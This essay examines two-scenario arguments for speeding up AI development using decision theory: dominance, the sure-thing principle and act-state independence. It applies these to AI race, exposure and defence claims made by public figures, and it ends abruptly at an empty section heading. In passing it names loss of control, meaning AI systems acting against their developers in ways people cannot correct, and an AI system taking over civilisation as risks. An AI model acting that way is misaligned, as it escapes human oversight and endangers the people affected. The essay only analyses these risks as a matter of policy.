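# Hidden premises in two-scenario arguments for accelerating AI development

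## The argument and the people who make it

According to two-scenario arguments for accelerating AI development, faster development is better whether the dangers of AI are overblown or real. If advanced AI poses no catastrophic danger (the overblown-risk scenario), going fast has no downside and brings medical, scientific and economic gains sooner. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe (the real-risk scenario), going fast is necessary, usually on the grounds that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise build it first. On this reasoning, one should choose speed, and nobody has to settle how dangerous AI is before choosing.

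That last step makes the argument attractive. Specialists disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and governments have to set policy in the meantime. If the argument is sound, it holds equally well whether someone puts the chance at one in a thousand or one in three.

Accelerating here means choosing to develop AI faster than one otherwise would, whether by spending more or by declining to impose rules. Racing means accelerating to reach a capability before a rival does, and an AI race occurs when two or more companies or states race each other. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent people in every kind of intellectual work. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write that deciding to race for AGI implies two priorities: avoiding anything that slows one's own frontier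 development, and trying to slow that of competitors.

The catastrophes in question are mainly misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, for example to build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' wishes in ways people cannot correct. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and defined it as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination", which is much more than ordinary military superiority.

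### The table and the ranking it needs

| | Overblown-risk scenario | Real-risk scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerate** | (a) Benefits arrive early and the country keeps its lead | (c) Dangerous, but a more careful actor arrives first, or the danger passes sooner, or defences are ready |
| **Hold back** | (b) Benefits arrive late and rivals gain ground, with no added safety in return | (d) A worse actor arrives first, or the danger lasts longer, or attackers meet weak defences |

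The argument requires (a) to be better than (b) and (c) to be better than (d). Both comparisons are within a column. Comparisons across columns don't matter, so (c) may be a terrible outcome. Someone could believe that accelerating in the real-risk scenario carries a one-in-five chance of human extinction and still accept the argument, provided that holding back would be worse. If both comparisons hold, accelerating is better than holding back in every scenario the argument considers, which decision theorists call dominance.

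A different two-by-two table, whose columns stand for what a rival does, often appears in writing about AI races and is easy to confuse with this one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use such a table to set out the case for racing before they argue against it. An actor who races alone gets 4 units of value. Two actors who both hold back get 3 each, two who both race get 2 each, and an actor who holds back while the other races gets 0. (Only the order of these numbers matters.) Racing is better for each actor whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. But if both race, each gets 2 when they could have had 3 by both holding back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

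The uncertainty in that game is about another player, who can watch and respond, whereas in the two-scenario table it is about the technology itself. Nobody makes the technology less dangerous in principle by holding back. The most common form of the two-scenario argument implicitly combines the two tables. It takes the payoffs in its right-hand column from the bottom of the prisoner's dilemma table, where the rival is already racing, so accelerating yields 2 and holding back yields 0.

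### Three reasons for speed when the risks are real

People who favour acceleration give broadly the same reasons for the left-hand column but disagree about the right-hand one, where they give at least three separate reasons for speed. A reader can accept any of these and reject the others.

In the race version of the argument, the alternative to accelerating is that a worse actor develops AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind it: that AGI is feasible soon; that whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage; that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage; and that some other actor is racing too, or probably will.

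The argument depends mostly on the second of these. Scott Alexander, in the essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, points out that "winning" is crucial only if there is some threshold past which the leader cannot be caught. Without one, AI is like electricity, cars or stealth bombers, where being ahead helps but the laggard copies the technology and catches up. For much the same reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to call ordinary economic competition in AI a race, observing that there is no such thing as a GDP race. So the race version of the argument is most persuasive when AI is very powerful, which is also when worries about losing control of it are hardest to dismiss.

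The exposure version holds that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and that faster progress gets it out sooner. This argument does not depend on who builds the technology. Bostrom makes a similar point in a remark quoted in the post *Bostrom Goes Unheard*: "I would like the AI before some radical biotech revolution." He reasons that if advanced synthetic biology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology, then AI, humanity has to survive three separate existential threats. If AI comes first and goes well, it can deal with the other two. If each step carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction, an invented figure, the chance of survival would be 73 per cent on the long route and 90 per cent on the short one. Bostrom's point supports developing AI before other dangerous technologies, but it does not directly support speeding up all of them at once, which would leave their order unchanged.

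The defence version is that only advanced AI can defend against advanced AI. The clearest examples concern misuse. The skill an attacker uses to find a hole in a computer network also lets the owner find it, and a defender without comparable tools will lose. Another form concerns loss of control. On this view, researchers learn how to keep powerful systems in line mainly by studying such systems, and later by using them to work on the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher for this purpose and that Google DeepMind also expects AI to help people oversee AI. If safety research does advance only as fast as the frontier, slowing the frontier does little to improve safety.

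### What advocates have said

Marc Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023, comes closest to containing both halves of the argument in a single text. Andreessen considers five commonly raised risks and rejects four: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or produce crippling inequality. He calls the first "a profound category error", arguing that AI has no goals and is mathematics and code that people own and control. He accepts the fifth risk, misuse, agreeing that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile states to do harm.

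He answers the fifth risk with the defence version. He argues that a ban would fail because the ingredients of AI are mathematics and software, which are available to anyone, and only a worldwide police state could suppress them. He says governments should enforce existing criminal law and use AI for cyberdefence, biological defence and the pursuit of terrorists. He then adds a last risk, "probably the scariest at all", which is that China achieves global dominance in AI and the West does not. His remedy is to "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can", which he says is also the best way to offset the real risks.

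So the a16z essay contains two claims, that the risks are overblown and that real risks call for speed, and one recommendation that follows from both. Andreessen confidently sorts the risks into false ones and true ones. He never makes the full two-scenario argument, which would require him to suppose that he might be wrong about loss of control and then ask whether speed would still be the right policy. In a conversation introduced by Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), he was still making the practical case, arguing that many of the largest barriers to progress are regulation, policy choices and infrastructure constraints rather than technology.

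Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the most influential statement of the race version in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He takes the risks seriously throughout. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will have a decisive military advantage, and that "the United States must win". He wants a healthy lead partly because it would give democratic countries a "margin of error" during the volatile period when superintelligence arrives, and because he thinks only American leadership could produce a non-proliferation regime for it. He is arguing for speed now to allow caution later, and this reasoning does not apply to the scenario in which the risks are overblown.

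Both themes returned in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the leading AI developers to slow down, and several of his rivals agreed. President Trump answered reporters in Ireland on 13 September. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep that lead, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He accepted that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a conference. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes Trump calling the alarm "a hoax" and adding, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world."

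Trump states both halves here within a minute of each other, though he does not join them with an "if". His government's conduct complicates the first half. Garekar also recounts that in June 2026 the White House used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. An administration that thought every AI risk imaginary is unlikely to have done that. More likely, Trump regards takeover by machines as fantasy and misuse by hackers as a real problem, the same distinction Andreessen made three years earlier.

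David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, is a less straightforward case. In June he applied the race version of the argument to rules, warning that overregulation could erase the United States' lead over China, which he put at only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September, however, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed the proposal's requests for a government approval process and an antitrust waiver, and said the waiver would let them "form a cartel". He thought product liability and market pressure were enough discipline.

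The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, made a similar argument. He said on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government regulated AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium was impossible "because then we will lose our edge to China", which he said would have serious consequences for national security. But he also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

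That permission is hard to reconcile with the race version of the argument. A lead of six to nine months shrinks just as fast when the leading American companies slow down voluntarily as when Congress makes them. If the lead is vital, Sacks and Johnson ought to object to both. Their remarks make more sense as a view about who should decide the pace, which is reasonable to debate but is a separate question from whether faster is better.

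The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) comes closer to reasoning under uncertainty. In *The AI danger that matters most*, he writes that "no one knows yet what the fast-moving field of AI will bring," but argues that falling behind China is the real threat. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who wants America to be "as careful about it as humanly possible" but says it cannot slow down. Brose argues that because AI improves AI, a country that falls behind may never catch up, whereas in the Cold War it could build more missiles. This argument supplies the threshold Alexander asked for, but leaves open how careful America can be while keeping pace with China.

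Others use only part of the argument. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports often hearing that America must slow down before it builds something uncontrollable, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. This is only the right-hand column, and its first step is an explicit statement that the danger is real. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, names two ways to win, which are to reach superintelligence first or to own the freely downloadable models on which everyone else builds. The second resembles a contest over market share and has no obvious end point.

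People on all sides of the debate accuse others of acting from self-interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes AI companies promoting the story of a race with China because it served them. Its example is Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, who took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Sacks suspects that the companies asking for a slowdown want rules that would hobble newer rivals. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks American firms all want others to slow down while they keep going. Some of these accusations may well be true, but they don't bear on whether (c) is better than (d).

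None of these people states the full argument, which puts both scenarios as conditionals and draws a conclusion from the pair. The two-scenario argument is a reconstruction from claims that its sympathisers often make separately, so it would be unfair to attribute it to Trump or Andreessen as their considered position. It is worth reconstructing because anyone who says both that the dangers are exaggerated and that the race is too important to lose can be asked what follows if the dangers are not exaggerated, and this argument is the natural reply.

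### Eight unstated premises

The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* remarks that the case for beating China to powerful AI looks straightforward but "conceals several premises". The two-scenario argument conceals more, since it has a second branch to support. It relies on eight:

1. **The choice does not change the chance of disaster.** All three versions need this in order to set the probabilities aside. The exposure and defence versions sit awkwardly with it, because both recommend speed on the ground that speed makes disaster less likely.

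2. **The two scenarios cover every case.** All three versions need it. If there is a third possibility in which holding back is better, winning on two branches proves nothing about the third.

3. **Speed is costless if the risks are overblown.** All three versions need it, because they share the left-hand column. A weaker form would do, in which speed has costs and the benefits exceed them.

4. **Being first protects.** The race version depends on it entirely. The defence version needs something milder, that defenders get strong systems before attackers do. The exposure version can do without it.

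5. **Rivals go equally fast whatever one does.** This too belongs to the race version: if restraint on one side slowed the other, holding back would not have to mean losing. The defence version borrows it when it takes for granted that attackers will have powerful AI in any case.

6. **Speed shortens the danger.** Only the exposure version needs this. It requires that the dangerous period has an end, that faster progress brings the end closer, and that hurrying does not make the period more dangerous by a larger amount.

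7. **Defence outpaces offence.** The defence version needs it, since general acceleration hands better tools to attackers as well. A believer in the race version could give it up and hope that the winner will be strong enough to stop attackers by other means.

8. **The only choices are to race or to stop, once and now.** All three versions need it, because the table has just two rows. Developing some things faster than others, slowing down by agreement, and waiting for better evidence before deciding do not appear in it.

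## When reasoning by cases is sound

The first premise on that list, that the choice does not change the chance of disaster, comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Reasoning by cases means asking what would be best if something were true and if it were false, then acting on the answer if it is the same both times. People do this every day and it usually works, but philosophers have known for more than two thousand years that it can go badly wrong, and they can now say fairly precisely when.

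### Dominance and the sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage set out decisions as tables in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The rows are the available acts, the columns are the possible states of the world, and each cell holds the outcome of one act in one state. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the person choosing values it. One act dominates another if its outcome has the higher utility in every state. Under the dominance principle, a rational person prefers the dominating act.

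In most decisions, no act dominates, meaning that none is better in every possible case. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it has a utility of 0 in the rain and −1 on a dry day, while leaving it at home has a utility of −10 in the rain and 0 on a dry day. Each choice is better in one kind of weather, so she needs a forecast. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, weighting each utility by its probability and adding the results gives an expected utility of −0.7 for taking the umbrella and −3 for leaving it. Had one choice been better in both kinds of weather, she could have ignored the forecast. A two-scenario argument for accelerating AI development, if sound, would likewise let policymakers choose without estimating how probable each scenario is.

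Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells Savage's example of a businessman considering buying a piece of property. The businessman thinks the result of the next presidential election matters to the purchase. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican was. So he should buy now, without estimating either candidate's chances. Savage called this the sure-thing principle: if a person prefers one act to another knowing that some event has happened, and also prefers it knowing that the event has not happened, then he should prefer it when he knows nothing about the event. Savage thought that almost no other principle of decision outside logic "finds such ready acceptance".

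The sure-thing principle covers some cases that dominance, as defined above, does not. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that "knowing that an event happened" can mean either that no uncertainty remains, so each act has one definite outcome, or that one question is answered while others stay open. A businessman who learns that the Republican has won still doesn't know what the property will fetch in ten years, so he is comparing two uncertain prospects rather than two definite outcomes. Similarly, in the two-scenario argument, someone who learned for certain that advanced AI was dangerous would still not know whether a catastrophe would happen.

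Zaffalon and Miranda (2021) stress in *The Sure Thing* that the principle is not a law of logic and can fail. People can easily mistake it for such a law because it is so natural.

### Proofs that precautions are pointless

The oldest known failure of reasoning by cases is the lazy argument, which ancient critics of fatalism used to make that doctrine look absurd. Cicero's *On Fate* contains the earliest surviving full version. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

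The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate and so needed an answer, replied that some events are "co-fated." If a patient is fated to recover, then whatever brings about the recovery is also fated, which may include the doctor's visit. His answer works just as well for people who don't believe in fate. The patient's recovery depends partly on what the patient does, so it makes no sense to hold the recovery fixed while varying the treatment.

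The philosopher Michael Dummett discussed a version of the same argument set in wartime Britain. *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision* (Charlow 2020) gives it in the wording of another philosopher, Robert Stalnaker. During an air raid, a man reasons that he will either die or survive. If he is going to die, precautions will be ineffective. If he is going to survive, precautions are unnecessary. He concludes that precautions are pointless either way, so he stays out of the shelter.

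Stalnaker argued that the conclusion of each half of this argument is reasonable but does not strictly follow. The man may survive because he went to the shelter, so he can't assume that he survives and then infer that he doesn't need the shelter.

Charlow thinks a parallel argument about smoking is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone enjoys smoking but would much rather avoid cancer. If she is going to get cancer, it is better to smoke, because she will at least have had the pleasure. If she isn't going to get cancer, it is also better to smoke. Given her preferences, both statements seem true, yet it doesn't follow that she should smoke. Charlow concludes that the smoker has set up the question badly. Dividing the possibilities into "cancer" and "no cancer" hides the main reason not to smoke, which is that smoking makes cancer more likely.

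The argument that AI will either destroy us or not, and that caution is therefore either useless or unnecessary, repeats the air-raid argument. Few advocates of acceleration say anything so crude, but arguments that seem more respectable can contain the same mistake.

### Jeffrey's disarmament example

The air-raid argument tempts nobody to stay out of the shelter, but the philosopher Richard Jeffrey chose an example whose conclusion many people wanted to believe. In "Dominance, and a Fallacy", a section of *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he considered this argument for nuclear disarmament. If war comes, it will be less terrible without nuclear weapons. If peace lasts, it will be better without them too, because they can go off by accident. So a country should disarm, whether or not there is going to be a war.

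Titelbaum puts numbers on the example and assumes that a rival nation will copy whatever the country does:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −100 | 0 |
| **Disarm** | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 in both columns. But people who believe in nuclear deterrence think that weapons on both sides make war much less likely. Suppose they put the chance of war at 10 per cent if both countries arm and 80 per cent if both disarm. The expected utilities are then:

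- Arm: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10
- Disarm: 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30

Arming has the higher expected utility, although it is worse in every column. With these utilities, arming is better only if disarming would raise the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points, so someone who expected it to rise from 10 per cent to 50 per cent should still disarm. The example doesn't refute the case for disarmament, but it does show that one can't settle the matter without asking how the choice affects the chance of war.

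The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes Jeffrey's conclusion that the argument needs an extra premise, namely that war is equally probable whichever act the country performs. He added that a supporter of disarmament could defend this premise by conceding that deterrence prevents some deliberate wars but arguing that the added danger of accidental war cancels the benefit. That is an empirical claim and needs evidence.

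The faulty argument in this example favours restraint and overlooks an effect that favours building the weapons. People who want to slow AI down can make the same mistake as people who want to speed it up.

Jeffrey later modified Savage's businessman example to challenge the sure-thing principle. As Pearl describes it, the election is now for mayor, and the businessman believes that buying the property will improve the chances of the Democrat, who he thinks would be a disaster for the city. Buying is a good deal after the election, whoever has won, but a terrible one before it, because it helps bring about the result he fears.

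### Act-state independence

The missing condition in all these cases is act-state independence, which means that the choice made does not change how likely each state is. The reason for requiring it is a matter of arithmetic. With two states, the expected utility of an act is

p × (utility in the first state) + (1 − p) × (utility in the second state),

where p is the probability of the first state. If p is the same for both acts, the act with the higher utility in each state must have the higher average, and this is true for every value of p. That is why a person with a dominating act can ignore the probabilities. If p differs between the acts, the dominating act may put more weight on the bad state, and its average can then be lower.

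Decision theorists disagree about what kind of independence to require. Evidential decision theorists, whose theory grew out of Jeffrey's work, ask whether learning that you had chosen an act would change your estimate of the state's probability, while causal decision theorists ask whether the act would influence the state. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that this is the basic difference between the two theories.

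Evidential and causal decision theory can give different advice when an act is a sign of something bad but not a cause of it. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer. If he had been right, taking up smoking would have been evidence of having the gene but would have done no harm. The textbook chapter gives an example in which smoking adds 1 unit of utility, cancer subtracts 10, and the chance of cancer is 80 per cent among people who smoke and 20 per cent among people who don't. On the evidential calculation smoking scores −7 and abstaining −2, so someone who believes Fisher's hypothesis should abstain. A causal theorist would advise him to smoke if he enjoys it, since abstaining can't change his genes. Jeffrey later questioned in *Decision* whether cases like this are real decisions, because a smoker who believes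 the hypothesis is mostly finding out what his genes have already inclined him to do.

Pearl sides with the causal theorists and thinks Jeffrey's condition was stricter than necessary. On his version, the sure-thing principle applies to any event B that satisfies

P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)),

where f and g are the two acts and "do" marks the difference between performing an act and merely observing that someone performed it. A statistical link between act and event does no damage, provided the act doesn't influence the event. (Even this may not be the last word, since Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, offer counterexamples to the causal form of dominance.)

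The dispute hardly matters for the two-scenario argument. If smoking causes cancer, it is both a sign and a cause of the disease, which counts against smoking under both theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that acts that are evidence of a good outcome usually also help to produce it. If hurrying leads AI developers to skip safety tests, then accelerating both raises the chance of a catastrophe and is evidence that the chance is higher. The theories would differ only if accelerating were a sign of danger without adding to it, for instance if governments sped up only when their rivals had already become reckless.

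### The argument in numbers

Suppose someone sets out the decision about AI in the way Charlow's smoker set out hers, with one column for a future without a catastrophe and one for a future with one. The payoffs here are invented:

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerate** | 10 | −50 |
| **Hold back** | 8 | −60 |

Accelerating scores 2 points higher if nothing goes wrong, because the benefits arrive sooner, and 10 points higher if there is a catastrophe, perhaps because a country that has accelerated has better tools for coping with one. If accelerating does not change the chance of catastrophe, being better in both cases makes it better overall. At a 10 per cent chance, its expected score is 4, against 1.2 for not accelerating. At 30 per cent, the scores are −8 and −12.4.

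Now suppose the chance is 30 per cent when accelerating and 10 per cent when holding back:

- Accelerate: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8
- Hold back: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−60) = 1.2

Holding back is better by 9.2, even though its payoff is lower in both columns. Accelerating can be the worse choice even if it less than triples the risk. If holding back carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, accelerating is worse once its own chance exceeds about 14.7 per cent. Whether accelerating does raise the risk is an empirical question that can't be settled from the payoff table.

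The most plausible defence of independence is that the person or organisation choosing is too small to affect the chance of catastrophe. Andreessen's point that the mathematics and software behind AI are available to anyone gives this some support. If other developers will build the same systems at the same speed anyway, one company's decision to hold back barely changes the chance of catastrophe, so the company can safely reason by cases. That seems reasonable for a small start-up, but it is much harder to believe of the United States government or a company at the frontier, whose choices affect how quickly and carefully everyone else moves.

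Supporters of the exposure and defence versions expect speed to lower the risk. This violates independence but helps their case, because if accelerating has the better payoff in both scenarios and also makes the bad one less likely, its advantage grows. The argument therefore doesn't need strict independence, only that accelerating does not raise the chance of catastrophe by more than its better payoffs can make up for. But nobody can establish that without saying how speed affects risk.

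### Dividing the cases by danger instead

An advocate of acceleration can reasonably reply that the table has the wrong columns. The argument's two scenarios were that the risks are overblown and that they are real, not "no catastrophe" and "catastrophe". Whether the risks are real is a fact about the technology, and deciding to go faster does not make a safe technology dangerous. If the columns describe how dangerous AI is, the choice doesn't affect their probabilities, and reasoning by cases is legitimate.

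The reply is right about the method. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, use the same method for smoking. They replace the columns "you will get cancer" and "you won't" with "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer". Deciding to smoke doesn't affect which of these is true. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and David Lewis built versions of causal decision theory on this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Skyrms separated the factors a person can influence from those she can't, and Lewis used columns that are complete hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend on what she does.

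But when Schmidtz and Wright redraw the smoker's table, smoking no longer dominates. It is the better choice if it is harmless and the worse one if it causes cancer. She should have asked from the start how likely smoking is to cause cancer.

Much the same happens with AI. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent when accelerating and 20 per cent when holding back. If it isn't, there will be no catastrophe. These figures agree with the earlier ones, because half of 60 is 30 and half of 20 is 10. In the dangerous case, the expected values are:

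- Accelerate: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−50) = −26
- Hold back: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−60) = −5.6

The new table is:

| | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerate** | 10 | −26 |
| **Hold back** | 8 | −5.6 |

Accelerating is still better by 2 if AI is not dangerous, but it is worse by 20.4 if AI is dangerous, so it no longer dominates. Averaging each row still gives −8 and 1.2, because only the arrangement of the beliefs and payoffs has changed.

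On these figures, accelerating is now the better choice only if the chance that AI is dangerous is below about 9 per cent. Someone who puts that chance at one in a thousand should accelerate, but someone who puts it at one in three should hold back, because accelerating then scores −2 and holding back scores about 3.5.

If the table's columns are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", it is easy to say which act is better in each, but the choice of act affects the odds of each column. If the columns are "dangerous" and "not dangerous", the choice doesn't affect their odds, but the outcome in the "dangerous" column is uncertain, and its expected value depends on how likely a catastrophe is under each policy. An advocate who uses the second table has to argue for those likelihoods as well as showing that accelerating would be better if a catastrophe were certain either way.

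Some odds do favour acceleration. With the payoffs unchanged, the dangerous case comes out as follows:

| Chance of catastrophe if accelerating | Chance if holding back | Value of accelerating | Value of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | −26 | −5.6 | Hold back |
| 26% | 20% | −5.6 | −5.6 | Neither |
| 40% | 40% | −14 | −19.2 | Accelerate |
| 20% | 60% | −2 | −32.8 | Accelerate |

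The bottom row roughly matches what supporters of the race version expect, which is that a more reckless rival will lead if they hold back. If they are right, accelerating is better in both columns, so it is again the dominant choice, and the conclusion holds however likely it is that AI is dangerous.

The 26 per cent row shows that the argument holds if speed adds up to six percentage points of risk. That margin depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If the catastrophe payoffs were −1,000 and −1,010 instead of −50 and −60, the margin would shrink to less than half a percentage point. So for people who think the catastrophe could be human extinction, the size of the early benefits in the dangerous case hardly matters compared with whether speed makes extinction more or less likely.

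Nobody knows this for certain, and the smoking example is a poor guide to acting under that uncertainty. Schmidtz and Wright suggest that a sensible gambler who doesn't know whether smoking causes cancer would refuse to risk a disaster for a minor pleasure. That is good advice about cigarettes, because smoking may cause cancer and nobody expects it to prevent cancer. Faster AI development, however, could plausibly raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. If someone thinks the top and bottom rows of the table are equally likely to be right, her overall chance of catastrophe in the dangerous case is 40 per cent under either policy, and the payoffs favour accelerating. She would have to be about 60 per cent confident in the top row before holding back became the better choice in that case.

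## Scenarios the argument leaves out

An advocate can make the two scenarios cover every case by defining the risks as real if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe of any kind, and overblown if it couldn't. But each scenario then includes cases that call for different choices, so no single recommendation fits all of them.

The sure-thing principle permits broad columns like these, provided that accelerating is the better bet in each one given what is still unknown within it. That depends on how likely each case in the column is. People who make the race version of the argument usually picture one case under "real", in which some state will soon control a technology that lets it dominate the others, and the only open question is which state. At least four other cases need checking.

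### Dangerous AI that gives nobody a decisive advantage

In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz, who wrote the essay at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, separates four theses in the case for an American race against China:

- **Theoretical:** it is possible to build an AI that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
- **Beneficial hegemony:** other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to get that advantage first.
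- **Practical:** the United States can build such an AI in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment.
- **Race optimality:** trying to build it is America's best bet for making its values prevail, even if the attempt provokes its rivals or allies.

People usually argue about the last thesis and take the other three for granted. The last thesis compares racing with America's other options, so beating China would not be enough to make it true.

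Mateusz mainly doubts the practical thesis. Being much more powerful than an opponent often isn't enough to impose one's will, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and its advantage over China is far smaller than it was in those wars. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently repelled outsiders. Advocates often reply that AI will soon improve itself and outpace all competitors, but Mateusz points out that nobody knows what conditions such a process needs or where it would stop.

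The island is a poor example because outsiders have little to gain there, as he partly concedes. The wars are better evidence, but the Vietnamese and the Taliban won by outlasting a foreign army on their own soil. A state that could disable a rival's nuclear forces and data centres might not need to send an army. These cases show that a large lead may not be decisive, but they don't rule out a lead that would be.

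A lead might also be temporary. RAND, an American research organisation, contrasts two views of AGI. In the first, rivals gradually erode the early advantage through investment and imitation, and the main uncertainty is how long that takes. In the second, AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that let the leader entrench itself permanently. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, favours the first view. It argues that unless the advantage is decisive immediately, Chinese laboratories are probably well placed to follow, just as other countries ended America's monopoly on the atomic bomb. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that technical capability rarely translates cleanly into strategic advantage.

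Mateusz observes that a system might still be able to destabilise civilisation, or even take it over, without being able to reliably shift the balance of power towards one country.

He then asks what would happen if the United States raced anyway. It might gain no advantage, perhaps because research stalled or companies turned to narrower, more profitable products, which would be a fairly mild disappointment. A worse outcome would be a standoff like the Cold War, in which both sides kept building stronger military AI and neither dared to strike. Proxy wars could escalate, and the two sides would be tempted to connect unreliable systems to nuclear weapons.

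Alternatively, the United States might gain a real lead that was too small to let it dictate terms, and would have to use that lead before China caught up. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. Mateusz objects that this works only if China can't catch up without those chips. He doubts that America would launch a first strike, since it did not attack Moscow in the 1950s, when it was also ahead. Cyber sabotage looks difficult too, because Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare and China would be a harder target. He concludes that racing for the lead is pointless if America would use none of these options.

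"Pointless" is too strong. Mateusz himself allows that a lead might bring bargaining power, and Aschenbrenner wanted one partly as a margin for caution, which doesn't require dominance. Mateusz also says that anyone who finds it plausible that a decisive advantage is out of reach should probably reject racing. But someone who saw a one-in-three chance that it was within reach might still race if the stakes were high enough. Answering her requires comparing probabilities and payoffs, which the two-scenario argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

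If a lead in AI doesn't bring a decisive advantage, the race version of the argument depends on whether the benefits of a temporary lead outweigh the added danger of conflict and haste. This doesn't weaken the exposure and defence versions, because neither requires anyone to become dominant.

### Serious harm that people can recover from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slower process of people and organisations adopting those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. One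 of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

They expect more than trivial harm, and they worry about accidents, misuse, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. But they regard a catastrophic loss of control as speculative, and they think society can handle most of the other dangers with the kinds of tools it has used for earlier technologies.

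An advocate of acceleration would probably class this scenario as "overblown", but the left-hand column is based on the assumption that holding back adds no safety. If hasty deployment causes accidents and injustice, some delay does add safety. Still, people can recover from such harm and learn from it, so moving quickly and fixing mistakes is more reasonable here than it would be if a single failure could end everything.

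Whether acceleration is the better choice depends largely on what is accelerated. If adoption is the bottleneck, a better frontier model brings few immediate benefits, while training staff and adapting institutions may bring many. This scenario is also a problem for people who want to stop AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor don't favour a general slowdown, and they think drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted companies, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

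Recent progress gives some reason to doubt the theory. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at AI research and development, and that the gains are getting harder to measure. Adoption in hospitals and courts can still be slow when invention is fast, but AI companies can adopt their own tools without waiting for other organisations to reorganise. If AI speeds up AI research, slow adoption elsewhere may not slow frontier development very much.

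### Losing influence without a catastrophe

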